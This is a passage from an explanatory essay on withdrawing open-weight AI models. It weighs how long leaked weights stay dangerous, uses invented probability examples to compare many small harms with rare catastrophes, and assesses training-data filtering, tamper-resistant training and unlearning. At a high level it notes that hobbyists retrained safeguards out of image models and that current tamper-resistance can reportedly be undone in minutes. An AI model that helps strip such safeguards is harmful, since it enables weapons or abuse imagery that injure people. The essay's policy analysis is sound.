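How long a model stays dangerous probably differs by type of attack. Attacks on a software flaw stop working once customers install a fix, and defenders can use the same public model to find flaws in their own systems. Some organisations take years to install updates, though, and an old model might remain useful against them. Biological threats seem worse, since nobody can send out an update that makes people immune. Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.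 They compare the cooperation they want with the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly study how new technology affects the ban on such weapons. Measures like these would reduce the danger from every copy of a model, including copies nobody can find.

Old weights can also become more useful. Thorn found that offenders' images became more convincing even though many offenders were still building on Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably in part because hobbyists had trained it further. The same could happen with a language model if users combine it with better software or train it on new material. A test before release may therefore underestimate what people can do with the weights years later.

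If several equally capable models become public within a year, surviving copies of a withdrawn model add little danger, because nobody needs them. Withdrawing the model would then have achieved little as well. Surviving copies matter most when later developers are more careful, because the old file might then be the only public source of an ability that everyone else had decided to withhold.

### Many small harms or one very large one

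An obstacle that stops nine in ten people from making fake nudes prevents enough harm to be clearly worth having, even though the images the rest make still hurt people. If people would otherwise have made 10,000 such images, and everyone makes about the same number, the obstacle prevents about 9,000 of them.

The same reasoning is less comforting when a single success could kill thousands of people. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for an attack. Ninety-five are not very serious, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. The other five are determined, and each has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 63 per cent. If a withdrawal stops all of the first group and none of the second, the number of people trying falls by 95 per cent, but the chance of a successful attack falls only to about 41 per cent.

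These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how the danger is divided. If each of the 100 people had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and the withdrawal stopped 90 of them at random, the chance that at least one would cause harm would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent. The withdrawal helps either way, but it helps less if it stops the least dangerous people, as an obstacle that mainly takes patience to overcome can be expected to do.

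The image cases may also make the problem look worse than it is. Someone who wants to make a fake nude needs a photograph, a model and a computer, and getting the model may be the hardest part. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies and governments can interfere with each of these, even if the attacker already has the model. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which face fewer physical obstacles.

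There is little evidence about how large these risks are in practice, and Özcan and colleagues pointed out that the absence of catastrophic misuse by July 2025 did not prove safety. With image abuse, researchers can count pictures, notice an increase and press a host to act, but nobody can rely on getting similar smaller warnings before a rare catastrophe.

### What the weights contain

If a release is permanent, what the weights contain matters a great deal. A developer can try to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of them, or to make it hard for others to add it later.

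**Training-data filtering** is the simpler idea. Before training, the developer uses software to find and remove documents on harmful subjects, such as dangerous biology. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests after it has already learned the answers, so the knowledge is still there if someone undoes the refusals. Filtering should leave much less of it to uncover.

A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering training data was over ten times as effective as defences added later, and that the filtered models did not perform significantly worse in general. According to the institute, Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. The institute considers the selection of training data one of the two most important measures for open weights. The other is an audit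 in which testers have access to the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as they can, as OpenAI did in 2025.

"Ten times as effective" means that restoring the ability takes much more work, not that it is impossible. Filters also miss some harmful documents and remove some useful ones, and running them over a large part of the web is expensive. The institute says it is still unclear how a model's training data relates to the harmful abilities it later develops. A model might infer part of what the filter removed from the ordinary science that remained. It might also effectively use harmful information that a user gives it, because filtering does not remove its ability to read and reason.

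Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering some harmful material, but outsiders don't know the details of their current methods or how well those methods work. It is therefore hard to tell whether the joint study's results apply to the largest public models.

The filtering in Stable Diffusion 2 lasted without cooperation from hosts, but hobbyists could train explicit content back into a model because they had plenty of pictures to use. Restoring expert knowledge of weapons might be harder if the necessary documents are scarce or the person retraining the model does not know which ones to trust. In that case, filtering could protect a language model better than it protected an image model.

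People who disliked the filtered model stayed with version 1.5. Similarly, someone who wants a dangerous ability will choose whichever public model still has it, since a filtered release doesn't remove an older, unfiltered one. A careful developer can avoid adding to the danger by filtering its own model, but reducing the danger from public models as a whole would require the same care from every developer of a sufficiently capable model.

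Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's finished weights hard to modify for harmful purposes. During training, the developer simulates the retraining an attacker might attempt and adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. A related approach, called unlearning, tries to erase selected knowledge from a trained model. In principle, either method could protect every copy without requiring the developer to filter the original data and train again from scratch.

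Tamper-resistant methods have worked poorly so far. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current ones within minutes. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found these methods either too damaging to useful abilities or too easy to get around, but they think it is "far too early to dismiss" them. A developer who relied on this kind of protection when releasing a dangerous model would take a large risk, since nobody could strengthen the protection in existing copies if it failed.

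### If the image record understates the problem

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a leading general-purpose model after careful tests. Millions of people download it, and within weeks there are hundreds of versions without safeguards. A year later, researchers discover that further training lets the model give serious help with a biological weapon. The response is far better than any made to Stable Diffusion 1.5: the company deletes its page the same day, the large hosts remove every copy they can identify, and a new law bans possession.

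Withdrawing the model might still fail. It has been public for a year, and groups interested in hazardous abilities had good reason to save it early. They do not need a mirror, an index or other users, so the measures that made likeness models harder to find would not affect them. They would also learn from the announcement that the file on their disk is more valuable than they thought. Nobody can count these groups, and defences against what they might do could take years to build.

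On this view, the image cases are reassuring only because people looked at averages. Removing nine-tenths of Civitai's likeness models from public view probably protected many women. But if the models could help cause a catastrophe, the remaining tenth, or even a single private copy, might be enough for one to happen.

This argument depends on the model helping attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. If they still lacked the skill or materials, a lasting copy would matter much less.

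### If the image record overstates the problem

Hardly anyone tried to make the image withdrawals work, so we cannot tell from them how well a determined effort would do. DeepNude's makers put their program up for sale within a month. Runway took no action against mirrors, and Civitai gave archivists time to save models before deleting them. Hugging Face could have checked for known files and apparently did not.

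Hosts can act quickly when they have a reason. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after one copyright notice about LLaMA, and Hugging Face disabled a copy of LAION-5B after Thorn complained. If a model threatened mass deaths, governments would put far more pressure on hosts and on companies that rent out chips. Most hobbyists would have another model to use and would not want to protect this one. The file might be hundreds of times the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the developer might have filtered out the knowledge an attacker would need most.

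Under those conditions, most copies could disappear from public view, and the rest might belong mainly to archivists and researchers who would never use them for harm. An attacker who had not saved the model in time would have to find one of these people and persuade them to share it, which is much harder than finding a mirror on the site that once hosted the original.

Abuse images still circulate after decades of criminal law, which is the main reason to doubt that even this effort would remove every copy of a model. But those images come from very many sources, and new ones appear constantly. Only a few developers can train a leading language model, so there would be fewer files to pursue and fewer companies to persuade in advance. How much that helps depends largely on whether only a few people had downloaded the dangerous model before anyone noticed the danger, or millions were already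 using it for ordinary work.
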